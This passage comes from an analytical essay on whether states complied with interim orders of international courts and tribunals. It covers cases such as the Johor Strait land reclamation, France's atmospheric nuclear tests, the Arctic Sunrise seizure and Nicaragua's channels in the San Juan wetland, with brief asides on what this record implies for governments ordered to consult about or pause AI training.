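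All of the tonnages come from Japan, and later evidence cast doubt on them. CCSBT's catch tables carry a warning that reviews in 2006 suggested substantial under-reporting of catches over the previous 10 to 20 years, a period that includes 1999 and 2000. Australia's fisheries minister, quoted by World Fishing, said that an independent review had confirmed a Japanese overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes in 20 years. Spread evenly, that would be up to 8,900 tonnes a year, four times the experimental catch of 1999. Japan admitted overfishing and accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). Hidden landings by private boats would not prove that the government meant to defy the tribunal, but they mean that the 711 tonnes are a reduction in Japan's reported catch, and the actual reduction is unknown.

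### Singapore and the Johor Strait

On 4 July 2003, Malaysia began an arbitration against Singapore, which was building new land out into the strait between the two countries. Malaysia objected to work at Tuas, in the west, and around the island of Pulau Tekong, in the east, where the disputed part was called Area D. On 5 September it asked ITLOS for interim measures to stop the work.

The judges' order of 8 October 2003, reproduced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor* (2005), did not stop the reclamation. The judges considered measures for Tuas inappropriate. They unanimously told both governments to set up a group of independent experts, exchange information regularly, and agree on any temporary steps needed at Area D, "including suspension or adjustment" of the infilling. They also ordered Singapore not to reclaim land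 in ways that might cause irreparable prejudice to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment, and to take special account of the experts' reports.

Much of this followed what Singapore had already offered. At the hearing its lawyers accepted a joint study by independent experts and promised that Singapore would take no irreversible steps to build the stone facing, or revetment, around Area D until the study was complete. The judges noted these commitments in the order and told Singapore to carry them out. Such promises make an order easier to obey, but they also give the other side something specific to check.

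The two governments set up the expert group and hired a consultancy, DHI Water and Environment, to do the detailed studies, but they were much slower with the interim report. The judges had wanted it "as soon as possible", so that the governments would know whether the infilling at Area D needed to change while the full study went on. The governments sent it to the tribunals on 24 September 2004, fifty weeks after the order and six weeks before the experts finished the final report. By then it could do very little of what the judges intended. The final report, due by 8 October 2004, was also late. On 19 October the arbitrators granted the governments' joint request for an extension to 8 November, and the experts submitted the report on 5 November.

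The four-week overrun on the year-long study hardly matters, particularly since both sides asked for it. The delay to the interim report was more serious, and it favoured Singapore because only Singapore had dredgers at work. But Malaysia shared the duty to set up the group and agree on its terms, so the delay cannot count against Singapore alone.

Work very probably continued in the meantime. Nobody had ordered a halt, the arbitrators' account of the case mentions no suspension, and the settlement of April 2005 treats the completion of Area D's south-western bank as still to come. The settlement also offers slight evidence that Singapore kept its promise about the stone facing. Under it, Singapore was to replace "the existing sheetpile silt curtain" on the eastern side of Area D with the final revetment within 70 months. So eighteen months after the order, a temporary barrier still stood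 where the permanent one was meant to go, which Malaysia could have checked from its own shore.

Singapore and Malaysia accepted the experts' recommendations and signed the settlement on 26 April 2005. Singapore agreed to change the final shoreline of Area D by adding a recess (the "bite") and a projection (the "nose"). The experts had concluded that the bite would widen a neighbouring shipping channel and slow its currents, and Singapore undertook to keep the bite dredged to a depth of 12 metres. Singapore would pay 300,000 Singapore dollars to protect a Malaysian jetty against scour, the erosion of the seabed by currents, while Malaysia paid for the same work at another jetty. Singapore would also pay 374,400 Malaysian ringgit to compensate fishermen, at 5,200 ringgit each. A joint committee on the environment would monitor water quality and ecology in the strait. The governments left their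 maritime boundaries to later negotiations. On 1 September 2005 the arbitrators turned the agreement into a binding award at the request of both sides.

The link between order and outcome is much better documented here than in the tuna case. The settlement opens by citing the paragraph of the order that created the expert group, and in it both governments declared that the group's recommendations provided the basis for a full settlement. Singapore had been willing to have a joint study anyway, so the order may have added only a deadline and a mandate, though those can matter between neighbours who have been unable to agree on a procedure. Malaysia obtained a better shape for the reclaimed land and some modest payments, and Singapore finished its project.

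### Britain and the MOX plant

Britain received an even less demanding order in 2001. Ireland had asked ITLOS to suspend the authorisation of a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make reactor fuel from mixed oxides (MOX) of plutonium and uranium. Britain assured the judges that the plant would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea before the summer of 2002. On 3 December 2001 the judges found that the situation was not urgent enough to justify a suspension in the short time before the arbitrators could take over. They ordered both governments to cooperate by exchanging information about possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitoring the risks and, where appropriate, devising measures against pollution.

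Britain began commissioning the plant that month, which the order allowed, and reported that it was cooperating. The Annex VII tribunal reviewed the matter in June 2003, when Ireland asked it for stronger measures. It refused them and left the existing order in force. It did not find a breach, but it remarked that cooperation and consultation had perhaps not always been as timely or effective as they could have been. It is hard to say what would have counted as a breach, other than a refusal to communicate with Ireland. The tribunal never ruled on the plant's effect on the sea. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to outside arbitrators, and Ireland later withdrew its case.

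### India on the Kishenganga

The order that India received on 23 September 2011 set a clearer limit. India was building a hydroelectric project on the Kishenganga, a river that Pakistan calls the Neelum, and planned to send much of its water through a tunnel to another part of the river system. A court of arbitration formed under the Indus Waters Treaty let India continue work on the tunnels, temporary dams and underground foundations of the main dam. It forbade any permanent works on or above the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its full natural flow, and it told the two states to arrange joint inspections of the site. Inspectors can check compliance with such an order because permanent works across a river are difficult to hide.

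India took part in the case to the end. In February 2013 the arbitrators upheld its right to divert the water, subject to a minimum downstream flow that they fixed later that year, and they recorded no breach of the interim order. India probably did refrain from something it wanted to do, but the sacrifice was small. It had to delay one component for about seventeen months while it built the rest, and it then won the main point.

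India's cooperation over the Kishenganga did not carry over to the next dispute. India has refused to take part in the court now dealing with Ratle, although the treaty and the opponent are the same and the judges are again trying to restrict work on a dam wall. The difference is that India accepted the earlier court's right to hear the case but does not accept this one's. A prediction based on the Kishenganga case would have been badly wrong about India's attitude over Ratle, whether or not its engineers end up complying.

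### Nigeria and the San Padre Pio

Nigeria's navy seized the Swiss-flagged tanker San Padre Pio in January 2018, and the authorities accused those aboard of transferring fuel at sea without the permits Nigerian law required. Nigeria appeared before ITLOS in June 2019 and argued against any order. On 6 July the judges ordered Switzerland to post a bond or other security of 14 million US dollars. As soon as Switzerland had done so, Nigeria was to release the ship, its cargo and the four officers it had charged.

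The tanker left Nigeria in December 2021, about twenty-nine months after the order and almost four years after the seizure, when the two governments had negotiated an end to the case. Nigeria's duty to release it began only once the security was in place, so part of the delay may not count as disobedience. But more than two years is far from the prompt compliance that UNCLOS requires, and the ship appears to have been released because of the agreement between the governments. Nigeria had sent lawyers to Hamburg and respected the formalities there, so participation is a poor guide to whether a state will obey an order to release something it physically holds.

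### What a duty to cooperate can test

Singapore and Britain were able to obey their orders while continuing the projects their neighbours wanted stopped. A duty to consult is easy to satisfy in form, and a government visibly breaches it only by staying away. Because the duty binds both sides, they tend to share responsibility for any lesser failure, as they did in Johor. Judges also choose this kind of order when the danger is not imminent or when the respondent has already offered to talk. A state would probably behave well in those cases without an order, so counting them as orders obeyed makes the record of compliance look stronger than it is.

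One clause in the Johor order could have tested Singapore's compliance. It required Singapore to avoid serious harm, taking the experts' reports into account. If the experts had concluded that Area D was doing irreparable damage, Singapore would have had to choose between continuing its project and obeying the tribunal, and a joint study it had helped to commission would have been evidence against it. The experts instead found problems that engineers could fix at modest cost, so Singapore never faced that choice. Cooperation orders may work best this way, by producing findings that both sides have agreed in advance to accept. Malaysia obtained a change to the shoreline, a larger concession than Ireland got from Britain.

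The more specific instructions had more mixed results. Japan had offset about a third of its experimental catch when the order ended, and then recovered half of that amount. India kept permanent works off the riverbed but built everything else. Nigeria released the tanker very late. Ghana, which was banned from new drilling in 2015, belongs in the same group, and judges later examined its conduct directly. Each state's conduct has to be compared with what it would otherwise have done, which is possible because the judges named a tonnage, a place or a ship.

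If judges asked a state to consult its rivals and outside experts about training a powerful AI model, the record suggests that it would probably send a delegation, but it would be free to continue training. The Johor experts took thirteen months to report on the effects of land reclamation, and a developer could start and finish a large training run in that time.

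## Case histories: states that refused to appear

Iceland in 1972, France in 1973 and Russia in 2013 each wrote to the judges denying their jurisdiction over the dispute, then sent nobody to the hearing, which lawyers call non-appearance. An absent state is still a party to the case and subject to any interim order, although at the time of the Icelandic and French cases lawyers disagreed about whether ICJ orders were binding. A government that stays away also makes no promises for the judges to copy into the order, whereas Singapore and Britain helped to shape the orders they received. The judges told Iceland and France not to do something each had publicly decided to do, so those two governments' conduct is a harder test of what an order can achieve.

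### Iceland and the fifty-mile limit

In 1961 Britain and Iceland settled an earlier quarrel over cod by exchanging diplomatic notes. Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing limit, and Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension, after which either government could take a dispute to the ICJ. Ten years later Iceland told Britain that this promise had served its purpose and no longer applied. Britain sued on 14 April 1972. On 14 July Iceland issued regulations that would close the sea to foreign boats out to 50 nautical miles, starting on 1 September. Five days after the regulations were issued, Britain asked for an interim order.

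Iceland refused to appear before the International Court of Justice in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v. Iceland)* (1972). Its foreign minister replied that the vital interests of the Icelandic people were at stake, and that the government would neither accept the court's jurisdiction nor appoint anyone to represent it. Only Britain's lawyers came to the hearing. On 17 August, the judges voted fourteen to one to order Iceland not to enforce its new fishing regulations against British boats outside the old 12-mile zone, and not to punish the crews for fishing there. The order also told Britain to limit its annual catch to 170,000 tonnes.

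Britain had suggested a catch limit of 185,000 tonnes, its average catch for the 1960s. The judges used the average for 1967 to 1971 instead. The resulting limit was 18 per cent below what British boats had landed in 1971 but slightly above their 1970 catch. In a parallel case, they set West Germany a limit of 119,000 tonnes, 1,000 less than it had asked for. Although Iceland had sent no one to argue its case, the judges also took account of its dependence on coastal fishing and of the need to conserve the stock. Three judges declared that their votes implied nothing about who would win.

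Iceland enforced the regulations anyway. Its coastguard vessels towed cutters across the wires of British and German trawlers, so the crews lost their nets. The Icelandic government complained at the United Nations that the order purported to authorise the British catch. In May 1973 Britain sent frigates to protect its boats, even though the judges had told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The same month, an Icelandic gunboat fired on the trawler *Everton*. An Icelandic engineer died in August while repairing a gunboat that had collided with a British frigate.

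The order was due for review before 15 August 1973, and on 12 July the judges left it in force. One dissenting judge pointed to the numerous clashes between coastguard vessels and trawlers and thought the court should first have considered whether to change or withdraw the measures (International Court of Justice, 1973). His objection was fair, because by then the order was not protecting British fishing in practice and Britain was relying on its navy.

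The two prime ministers ended the clashes that autumn, after Iceland had threatened to break off diplomatic relations. Iceland had some leverage because it hosted an American airbase that mattered to NATO. The agreement of November 1973 let British boats take about 130,000 tonnes a year for two years, 40,000 less than the court's interim order had allowed. Iceland therefore did better by disobeying and then bargaining than it would have done by obeying. In July 1974 the ICJ held that Iceland was not entitled to shut British boats out unilaterally and that both sides had to negotiate. Iceland extended its limit to 200 miles the next year, and Britain gave way in 1976 after another winter of collisions. Iceland, with little more than 200,000 people, had ignored both the interim order and the judgment, so great powers are not the only states that can defy the court.

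The case also produced some compliance reports. The judges had told Britain to report to Iceland and the court on how it was controlling its catch, but placed no such duty on Iceland. The reports that the court printed in 1975, according to Völkerrechtsblog, therefore concern the side that had asked for the order. Anyone who measured obedience by the reports states filed would score the case well and miss that the order had failed in its main purpose.

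### France and the fallout from Mururoa

France had been testing nuclear weapons in the air above Mururoa and a neighbouring atoll in French Polynesia since 1966. Australia and New Zealand, thousands of kilometres away, detected fallout from the tests on their territory and sued France in the ICJ on 9 May 1973. France replied within a week that the court plainly had no power to hear the case, because France's 1966 acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction excluded disputes about activities connected with national defence. It declined to appoint an agent and asked the judges to strike the case from their list.

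Nobody disputed that some radioactive material reached Australia, but the two states disagreed about whether it did any harm. Australia argued that every additional dose of radiation carried some risk and that no state could impose that risk on another's population without its consent. France replied that the doses were negligible, a view supported by Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which had repeatedly reported that the fallout was no danger to public health. The judges did not choose between the two views. They thought it was enough for an interim order that the scientific material before them, including reports by a United Nations committee, did not rule out that Australia might later prove irreparable damage. This was a low bar, close to the "prudence and caution" that ITLOS would ask for in the tuna case a quarter of a century later.

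On 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. A second order that day covered New Zealand and three island territories linked to it. Neither order banned testing itself, so a test deep underground would have complied with both.

France exploded its next device over Mururoa on 21 July, 29 days after the order, while the crew of a New Zealand frigate, with a cabinet minister on board, watched from inside the danger zone France had declared. It carried out four more tests by the end of August. In January 1974 France withdrew its acceptance of the court's general jurisdiction, so that nobody could sue it on that basis again, and from June to September it ran another atmospheric series. Australia reported new fallout after each series. France defied the order until it had no more atmospheric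 tests planned.

On 8 June 1974, days before the second series of tests began, the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that the French nuclear programme could move underground once that summer's tests were over. The president, the defence minister and the foreign minister repeated this in public several times by mid-October. France held its last atmospheric test on 14 September 1974.

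On 20 December 1974, the judges held by nine votes to six that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state has accepted the statement or offered anything in return. France, which never appeared before the court, had therefore taken on a legal duty through its announcements to end its atmospheric tests. Since this was what Australia and New Zealand had wanted, the judges found that the dispute no longer had an object. They did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful or consider whether France had broken the interim order, which lapsed with the case.

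It is harder to say why France stopped. The order alone is a poor explanation, because France held two series of tests in defiance of it and cut its ties with the court between them. Diplomatic pressure was strong. Peru broke off relations with France in 1973, and Australian trade unions refused to handle French goods and post. But the pressure peaked in the summer of 1973, and France kept testing that summer and the next.

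The explanation that best fits the dates is that underground testing was ready. France gave this as its reason at the time, and it held its first underground test in the Pacific in June 1975, within nine months of its last test in the air. Engineers need time to choose an atoll, drill deep shafts and prepare the instruments, so they had probably begun well before the announcement. But readiness doesn't explain why France wanted to switch, since testing in the air was cheaper and simpler. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had given it up under a 1963 treaty that France refused to sign. The protests were presumably one reason France paid for the alternative, and the lawsuit gave them a focus and a date. The change of president in May 1974 may also have helped.

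The Nuclear Tests case probably had its clearest effect on how France worded its announcement that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. French ministers knew the case was still pending, and each public assurance made a judgment against France less likely. Once the ICJ had declared the assurances binding, France could not easily go back on them. France kept its promise, which covered only atmospheric tests. When it resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the ICJ refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

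A government ordered to pause AI training might follow France's example by finishing the training runs it had already scheduled and then announcing a pause for its own technical reasons. If the danger lay in the runs it had finished, it would hardly matter whether the pause counted as obedience.

### Russia and the Arctic Sunrise

On 17 September 2013, the Arctic Sunrise, a Dutch-registered icebreaker operated by Greenpeace, approached the Prirazlomnaya oil platform in the Pechora Sea with 28 activists and two freelance journalists on board. The platform, owned by the Russian energy company Gazprom, was about to start commercial production. It stood in Russia's exclusive economic zone, where Russia controls the natural resources but foreign ships may sail freely.

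Early on 18 September the activists launched five inflatable boats and tried to climb the platform. Coast guard officers fired shots, apparently hurting nobody, and detained two of the climbers. They then ordered the ship to stop and allow an inspection. The crew refused because the ship was in international waters, and sailed about 20 nautical miles away before coming back. On the evening of 19 September Russian special forces descended by rope from a helicopter and seized the ship. The coast guard began towing it the next day and reached Murmansk on 24 September.

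Russian investigators accused all thirty of piracy as an organised group. President Vladimir Putin conceded they were "obviously" not pirates, but said they had formally tried to seize the platform (Guilfoyle and Miles, 2014, *Provisional Measures and the MV Arctic Sunrise*). The investigators later replaced the piracy charge with hooliganism, which still carried a long prison term.

The Netherlands started an arbitration under UNCLOS on 4 October, waited the required two weeks, and on 21 October asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an interim order. Russia's embassy in Berlin replied the next day in a note, which the tribunal quotes in *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Kingdom of the Netherlands v. Russian Federation)*. Russia relied on a declaration it had made when it joined UNCLOS in 1997, refusing binding procedures in disputes about law enforcement connected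 with its sovereign rights at sea. It said it would therefore take no part in the arbitration or the ITLOS hearing, though it was still ready to look for a mutually acceptable solution. Bogush writes in *"Arctic Sunrise" Case in the International Tribunal* that Russia had never before boycotted a case between states in an international court.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) heard only the Dutch lawyers on 6 November. Between 18 and 22 November, courts in St Petersburg granted bail to all but one of the thirty detainees. On the afternoon of 22 November, the ITLOS judges issued their order by 19 votes to 2. According to the tribunal's *Tribunal Orders the Release of the Arctic Sunrise and the Detained Persons* (2013), once the Netherlands provided a bank guarantee of 3.6 million euros, Russia was to release the ship and everyone it had detained, and let them leave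 the country. Both governments were to report by 2 December.

The last of the thirty detainees was released on bail shortly after 28 November. On 2 December the Dutch government told Russia and the tribunal that the guarantee was in place, so Russia's duty to release the ship and the people began that day. Russia did not file a report or collect the guarantee.

Russia's parliament passed an amnesty on 18 December to mark twenty years of the country's constitution. The original bill would not have covered the activists, but deputies amended it at the last moment to include them, according to Oude Elferink (2019), in *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise*. All the foreigners among the thirty had left Russia by 29 December, 27 days after the Dutch provided the security.

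The ship stayed in Murmansk through the winter and spring. The Netherlands' *Report on compliance with the provisional measures prescribed by the Tribunal* (2013) gives the terms of the guarantee, which let the bank, a Moscow subsidiary of the Royal Bank of Scotland, cancel it if Russia had not picked up the original document by 2 June 2014. Russia lifted the ship's arrest on 6 June. The four-day gap may be chance, but it is what one would expect of a government that wanted to return the ship without seeming to do so in exchange for the guarantee, as the tribunal had ordered. After Greenpeace assessed the damage and made essential repairs, the ship sailed on 1 August and reached Amsterdam on 9 August.

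Published accounts differ on when Russia released the ship, and the date matters a good deal in judging this case. IISTL's *Compensation for the unlawful arrest and detention of the Arctic Sunrise* says Russia released the vessel and crew in late November 2013, which would be almost immediate compliance. In fact, Russia held the ship for six months after its duty to release it had begun.

### The awards and the settlement

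The arbitrators heard the case without Russia. On 26 November 2014 they held unanimously that Russia's 1997 declaration did not exclude the dispute from arbitration, and on 14 August 2015 they ruled on the merits. They found that Russia had broken UNCLOS by boarding the ship without Dutch consent and by arresting and prosecuting the people on it. They also found separate breaches in Russia's failure to comply with the interim order and its refusal to pay its share of the arbitrators' costs.

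The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Renders Award on Compensation* (2017) sets out what this cost. In an award dated 10 July 2017, which it published on 18 July, the tribunal told Russia to pay five sums:

- 1,695,126 euros for damage to the ship
- 600,000 euros for the wrongful arrest, prosecution and detention of the thirty
- 2,461,935 euros for the material losses that Russia's measures against them had caused
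- 13,500 euros for the cost of the bank guarantee
- 625,000 euros for the share of the arbitration costs that the Netherlands had paid on Russia's behalf

The award totals just under 5.4 million euros before interest. Very little of it penalized Russia for ignoring the interim order. The cost of the guarantee resulted directly from the order, and the arbitrators treated the month in which Russia had kept the foreigners in the country as an aggravating factor when they set the 600,000 euros for the detentions. But the Netherlands had asked for 1,000 euros per person for each day of detention and received about a third of that. The arbitrators had compared the case with harsher detentions elsewhere and concluded that conditions for the thirty had been at worst "not optimal". Still, the award went further than the ICJ's usual practice of only declaring that a state has breached an order.

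Russia rejected the awards, and in April 2018 its foreign ministry was still complaining that the arbitration overshadowed relations with the Netherlands. On 17 May 2019 the two governments announced a full settlement on confidential terms. Greenpeace said it would receive 2.7 million euros, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Award $3M to Greenpeace in Settlement* (2019). This was half of the principal and a little over two fifths of the total debt, which had grown to more than six million euros because most of the award had been earning interest since August 2015 at six percentage points above a near-zero market rate.

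Besides the payment, the settlement included a joint statement in which Russia accepted that a coastal state should tolerate some nuisance from protests at sea, and that any response must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Oude Elferink shows that this wording closely follows the award Russia had rejected. Greenpeace International's *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia* welcomed the statement as agreement with the substance of the ruling. Greenpeace had an interest in presenting it that way, and the statement also declares that neither government has given up its legal position. Russia had adopted some of the tribunal's legal reasoning and paid part of the damages without conceding that the tribunal was entitled to hear the case.

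### The Ukrainian naval vessels

Russia later faced a similar order in a military rather than an environmental dispute. On 25 November 2018 its coast guard fired on three small Ukrainian navy ships near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, and captured them with their 24 crew. Ukraine went to ITLOS the following April. Russia again stayed away from the hearing, but this time it sent the judges a memorandum arguing that it had excluded disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement. On 25 May 2019 the judges voted 19 to 1 to order Russia to return the sailors and ships immediately. They did not require Ukraine to post security.

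The sailors flew home on 7 September, fifteen weeks after the order, in an exchange of 35 prisoners from each side. Russia handed back the ships on 18 November and said its investigators had finished with them. The commander of the Ukrainian navy complained that the Russians had stripped them of equipment, including the toilets.

Everything the judges had named was back in Ukraine within six months. But the order had called for an unconditional release, and Ukraine had to give up prisoners of its own to get its sailors back. One of those prisoners was a man Dutch prosecutors wanted to question about the shooting down of a passenger jet over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia also had other reasons to act when it did, because the two countries' presidents were about to meet for the first time, in Paris with the leaders of France and Germany, to discuss the war in eastern Ukraine.

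### Why states stay away, and what it costs them

All three absent governments denied that the judges had jurisdiction. Cembrano-Mallari (2014), in *Non-Appearance and Compliance in the Context of the UN Convention*, argues that the exceptions to compulsory settlement under UNCLOS make non-appearance more likely because they leave so much room for disputing a tribunal's powers. That is probably right but incomplete, because a state can appear solely to contest jurisdiction without conceding anything. In 2001 France threatened to boycott an ITLOS case about a fishing vessel it had seized, then decided to attend to contest jurisdiction. Russia's objection to Georgia's case at the ICJ succeeded in 2011 because its lawyers were there to make it. Two years later, Russia stated another objection to jurisdiction in a one-page note instead of appearing.

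Domestic politics may explain absence better than legal objections. Iceland's parliament had voted unanimously for the new fishing limit, so sending lawyers to The Hague would have made the government seem willing to negotiate over it. A state that appears, loses and then disobeys must also explain why it is defying judges whose authority it accepted by pleading before them. A government that expects to disobey can avoid some of that embarrassment by staying away. If so, absence partly reflects an intention to disobey, and it would be a mistake to attribute absent states' poor compliance record to their absence.

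Staying away also harms a state's case less than one might expect. Even when the other side is absent, judges at the ICJ and ITLOS must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded before ruling for the applicant. In practice they also read whatever an absent government sends them, which is how the views of Iceland, France and Russia got on the record. In 1976 Turkey did not appear in a case that Greece had brought over Turkish oil exploration in the Aegean Sea, and the ICJ still refused Greece's request for an interim order.

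Other governments also drew little attention to Russia's boycott. *Arctic Sunrise (Netherlands v. Russia); In re Arctic Sunrise (Netherlands v. Russia)* (2016) cites the minutes of the 2014 meeting of UNCLOS members, held the year after the boycott. Several delegations stressed the importance of taking part in proceedings and complying with decisions, but that passage of the minutes does not mention Russia.

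An absent state loses influence over its case, as the Arctic Sunrise dispute shows. Russia did not choose an arbitrator, so the president of ITLOS appointed one in its place, along with three others, while the Netherlands kept the one it had picked. The ITLOS judges said that the Netherlands should not suffer for Russia's absence, so they would rely on the best available evidence, most of which was Dutch. Nobody appeared for Russia to propose a larger bond or milder terms like those Singapore got. The judges also rejected Russia's main argument about jurisdiction. Guilfoyle and Miles point out that even Vladimir Golitsyn, the Russian judge, who voted against the order, did not contest the finding that Russia's 1997 declaration did not exclude the dispute.

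The order may have been weaker because the judges heard only one side's case. Balcerzak (2018), in *Preserving the Effectiveness of UNCLOS Despite a Party's Non-Appearance*, reports criticism by Guilfoyle and Miles that the judges examined urgency only superficially, may have drawn conclusions from Russia's absence, and came close to giving the Netherlands its final judgment early. Balcerzak agrees only in part. He thinks the order to release the ship was reasonable, because the Netherlands had given specific reasons for urgency, such as the ship's need for intensive maintenance. He has more doubts about the order to let people facing criminal charges leave the country. Critics can later use such weaknesses to excuse disobedience, though Russia helped create them by not appearing.

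Russia seems to have learned something from this. It ignored the ITLOS hearing over the Ukrainian ships but took part in the arbitration, and in 2022 the arbitrators accepted part of its argument that the clash had been a military activity outside their jurisdiction. China, which has also refused to take part in an UNCLOS arbitration, has shown no such change.

### Defiance or unacknowledged compliance

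In the Arctic Sunrise case, Russia openly denied that the tribunal had any authority, sent no report, did not collect the bank guarantee and kept the ship for half a year. The arbitrators found a breach on these facts, and there is no serious argument that they were wrong. But the people on board were home five weeks after the order, and the ship followed. Russia also returned the Ukrainian sailors it had detained, and then their vessels. It may have been complying in both cases without admitting it.

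Russia said that it had applied its national law and that the order had played no decisive part. This is very likely true of the bail decisions. The first came four days before the order, and Balcerzak finds no indication that the expected ruling influenced them. The courts might have been trying to pre-empt the ruling, since its date was known in advance, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

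The order's effect on the amnesty is harder to judge. Somebody wanted the case closed badly enough to have the bill rewritten at the last moment. The order was one reason to want that, and the Winter Olympics in Sochi, which opened in February 2014, were another. In the same week as the activists' amnesty, Putin pardoned Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's most famous prisoner, and two members of the protest group Pussy Riot were freed under the same amnesty. No international court had ordered Russia to release any of these three. The activists would probably have gone home that winter without the order, although the Dutch case helped to keep them in the news.

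The ship's release came much later and has no such obvious alternative explanation. By June 2014 the Olympics were over and relations with the West had collapsed after Russia's annexation of Crimea, so Russia had little obvious reason to make a concession to the Netherlands. Russian investigators may have had no more use for the ship. The order and the arbitration still under way may also have made keeping it more trouble than it was worth. The release is the best evidence in the case that Russia complied without acknowledging it, but that inference rests mostly on the lack of a better explanation.

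The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems, because Russia released the sailors in exchange for prisoners. The order may still have mattered by defining what Ukraine could demand and making it awkward for Russia to put the men on trial.

How much each order required probably matters more than how we label Russia's motives. Iceland had to leave foreign trawlers alone in waters it regarded as its livelihood, and France had to interrupt its weapons programme. Both refused until they had what they wanted. Russia only had to release a protest ship, some foreigners and three small naval vessels, and it could do so late without losing anything it valued. The 2013 ITLOS order did not cover the oil platform, where Gazprom started production in December, the same month the activists went home.

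## Court findings on whether interim orders were broken

A state's own report on whether it obeyed an interim order is weak evidence, and its opponent's complaint is not much better. A finding in a final judgment is stronger because the judges have compared both governments' documents and heard each side answer the other. Judges have made such findings about Nicaragua's conduct in a border wetland and Ghana's offshore oil drilling. A third case, between Guyana and Venezuela, was still awaiting judgment in late November 2026.

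Courts rarely rule on whether a state broke an interim order, because the case has to reach a final judgment on the substance, which the tuna and nuclear test cases never did, and a party has to ask for the ruling. In the wetland case, Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had also fallen short of some of the measures but didn't ask for a finding, so the judges left the question open. A state that thinks its opponent complied has no reason to raise the matter, so judges mostly rule on suspected breaches, and the share of breaches among their findings is probably higher than among interim orders in general.

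The accusing state also has to prove its case, so a finding of no breach may mean only that it had too little evidence. Some findings rest on a fuller hearing than others. Both sides argued over Russia's ban on the Mejlis, but only the Netherlands appeared in the Arctic Sunrise arbitration.

### The channels at the mouth of the San Juan

The San Juan river flows from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. Nicaragua owns the water, and the right bank of the lowest stretch is the border with Costa Rica. In October 2010 Nicaragua started dredging the river to make it easier to navigate. Its workers, accompanied by soldiers, also dug a channel through Isla Portillos, a wetland on the right bank, to connect the river with a coastal lagoon. Costa Rica said that Nicaragua had occupied its territory. Nicaragua answered that the workers had only cleared an old natural channel that marked the true border.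 Costa Rica sued in the ICJ on 18 November and asked for an interim order the same day.

At the hearing, Nicaragua's lawyers told the ICJ (2011) that the clearing work was "over and finished", that the troops had left the area, and that Nicaragua would plant ten trees for every one felled. Such assurances sometimes persuade judges to refuse an order, but the court made one on 8 March 2011 because Nicaragua still meant to send people there from time to time. The order barred both states from sending or keeping any personnel, "whether civilian, police or security", in a disputed area of about 3 square kilometres, except that Costa Rica could send in civilians in certain circumstances to protect the environment.

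Costa Rica had asked for much more, including a halt to dredging the river. *Nicaragua troops told to avoid disputed border* (2011), a Reuters report in Stabroek News, noted that the judges did not order the dredging to stop. Nicaragua could therefore continue its main project and only had to stay out of a patch of swamp that it claimed to have left already.

The first disagreement over the order concerned civilians from a Nicaraguan environmental movement, who entered the area in large groups. Costa Rica called this a breach, and Nicaragua disagreed. In July 2013 the judges warned that organised groups of Nicaraguans there could cause incidents and so aggravate the dispute, but they never held that the groups' presence broke the order.

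*Joint declaration of Judges Tomka, Greenwood, Sebutinde and Judge ad hoc Dugard* (2015) describes how the serious breach came to light that September. On 13 September Costa Rica received satellite images showing two new channels in the disputed area, a dredger working in one of them and a Nicaraguan military camp on the beach nearby. It complained to Nicaragua three days later. President Daniel Ortega ordered an investigation, but on 18 September, without waiting for the result, the foreign ministry replied that Nicaragua had authorised no works there. The investigators then found that Edén Pastora, the government's delegate for the dredging, had ordered both channels. On 21 September Ortega told Pastora to stop and withdraw the dredger, and Pastora did.

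Nicaragua did not disclose this for nearly three weeks. Costa Rica, relying on the denial, asked the court for a new order on 24 September, and Nicaragua admitted the truth on 10 October, four days before the hearings. Costa Rica proposed that the two sides agree on the text of an order to avoid the cost of a hearing, but Nicaragua refused. Nicaragua also defended the military camp, saying it stood on a beach just outside the disputed area.

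On 22 November 2013 the judges found that the camp was inside the area. They reaffirmed the 2011 measures and added new ones (ICJ, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, 2013). Nicaragua had to stop all dredging and other activity in the area, fill in a trench on the beach, and remove its personnel and keep them out. It also had to keep out private persons under its control, a measure that covered the environmental groups.

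Nicaragua seems to have obeyed this time. Costa Rica did not allege that it later breached any of these instructions. It argued only that some of Nicaragua's conduct after November 2013 had aggravated the dispute, and the judges did not think the evidence proved that.

The second order was more detailed than the 2011 one, Nicaragua could no longer blame an official acting on his own, and it now knew that Costa Rica was buying satellite pictures. Nicaragua was also suing Costa Rica over a road along the river, which gave it a reason to look obedient to the judges. But the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because Nicaragua filed it in December 2011 and Pastora still dug the channels after that.

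### The 2015 finding and what the breach cost

By the final hearings, in 2015, Nicaragua had admitted that the two channels infringed the 2011 order. Its lawyers argued that a formal finding would be "redundant", because the judges had already described the facts when they made the second order. The judges disagreed. According to the ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), the earlier description had served only to protect the parties' rights while the case went on, and the final judgment was the proper place to assess compliance. The court also held that Nicaragua remained responsible for the breach even if the breach had ended.

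The judges found unanimously that Nicaragua had broken the order by digging the two channels and establishing a military presence. This is about as strong as evidence of disobedience gets, because Nicaragua had conceded most of the facts and the judge it nominated, Gilbert Guillaume, joined the finding.

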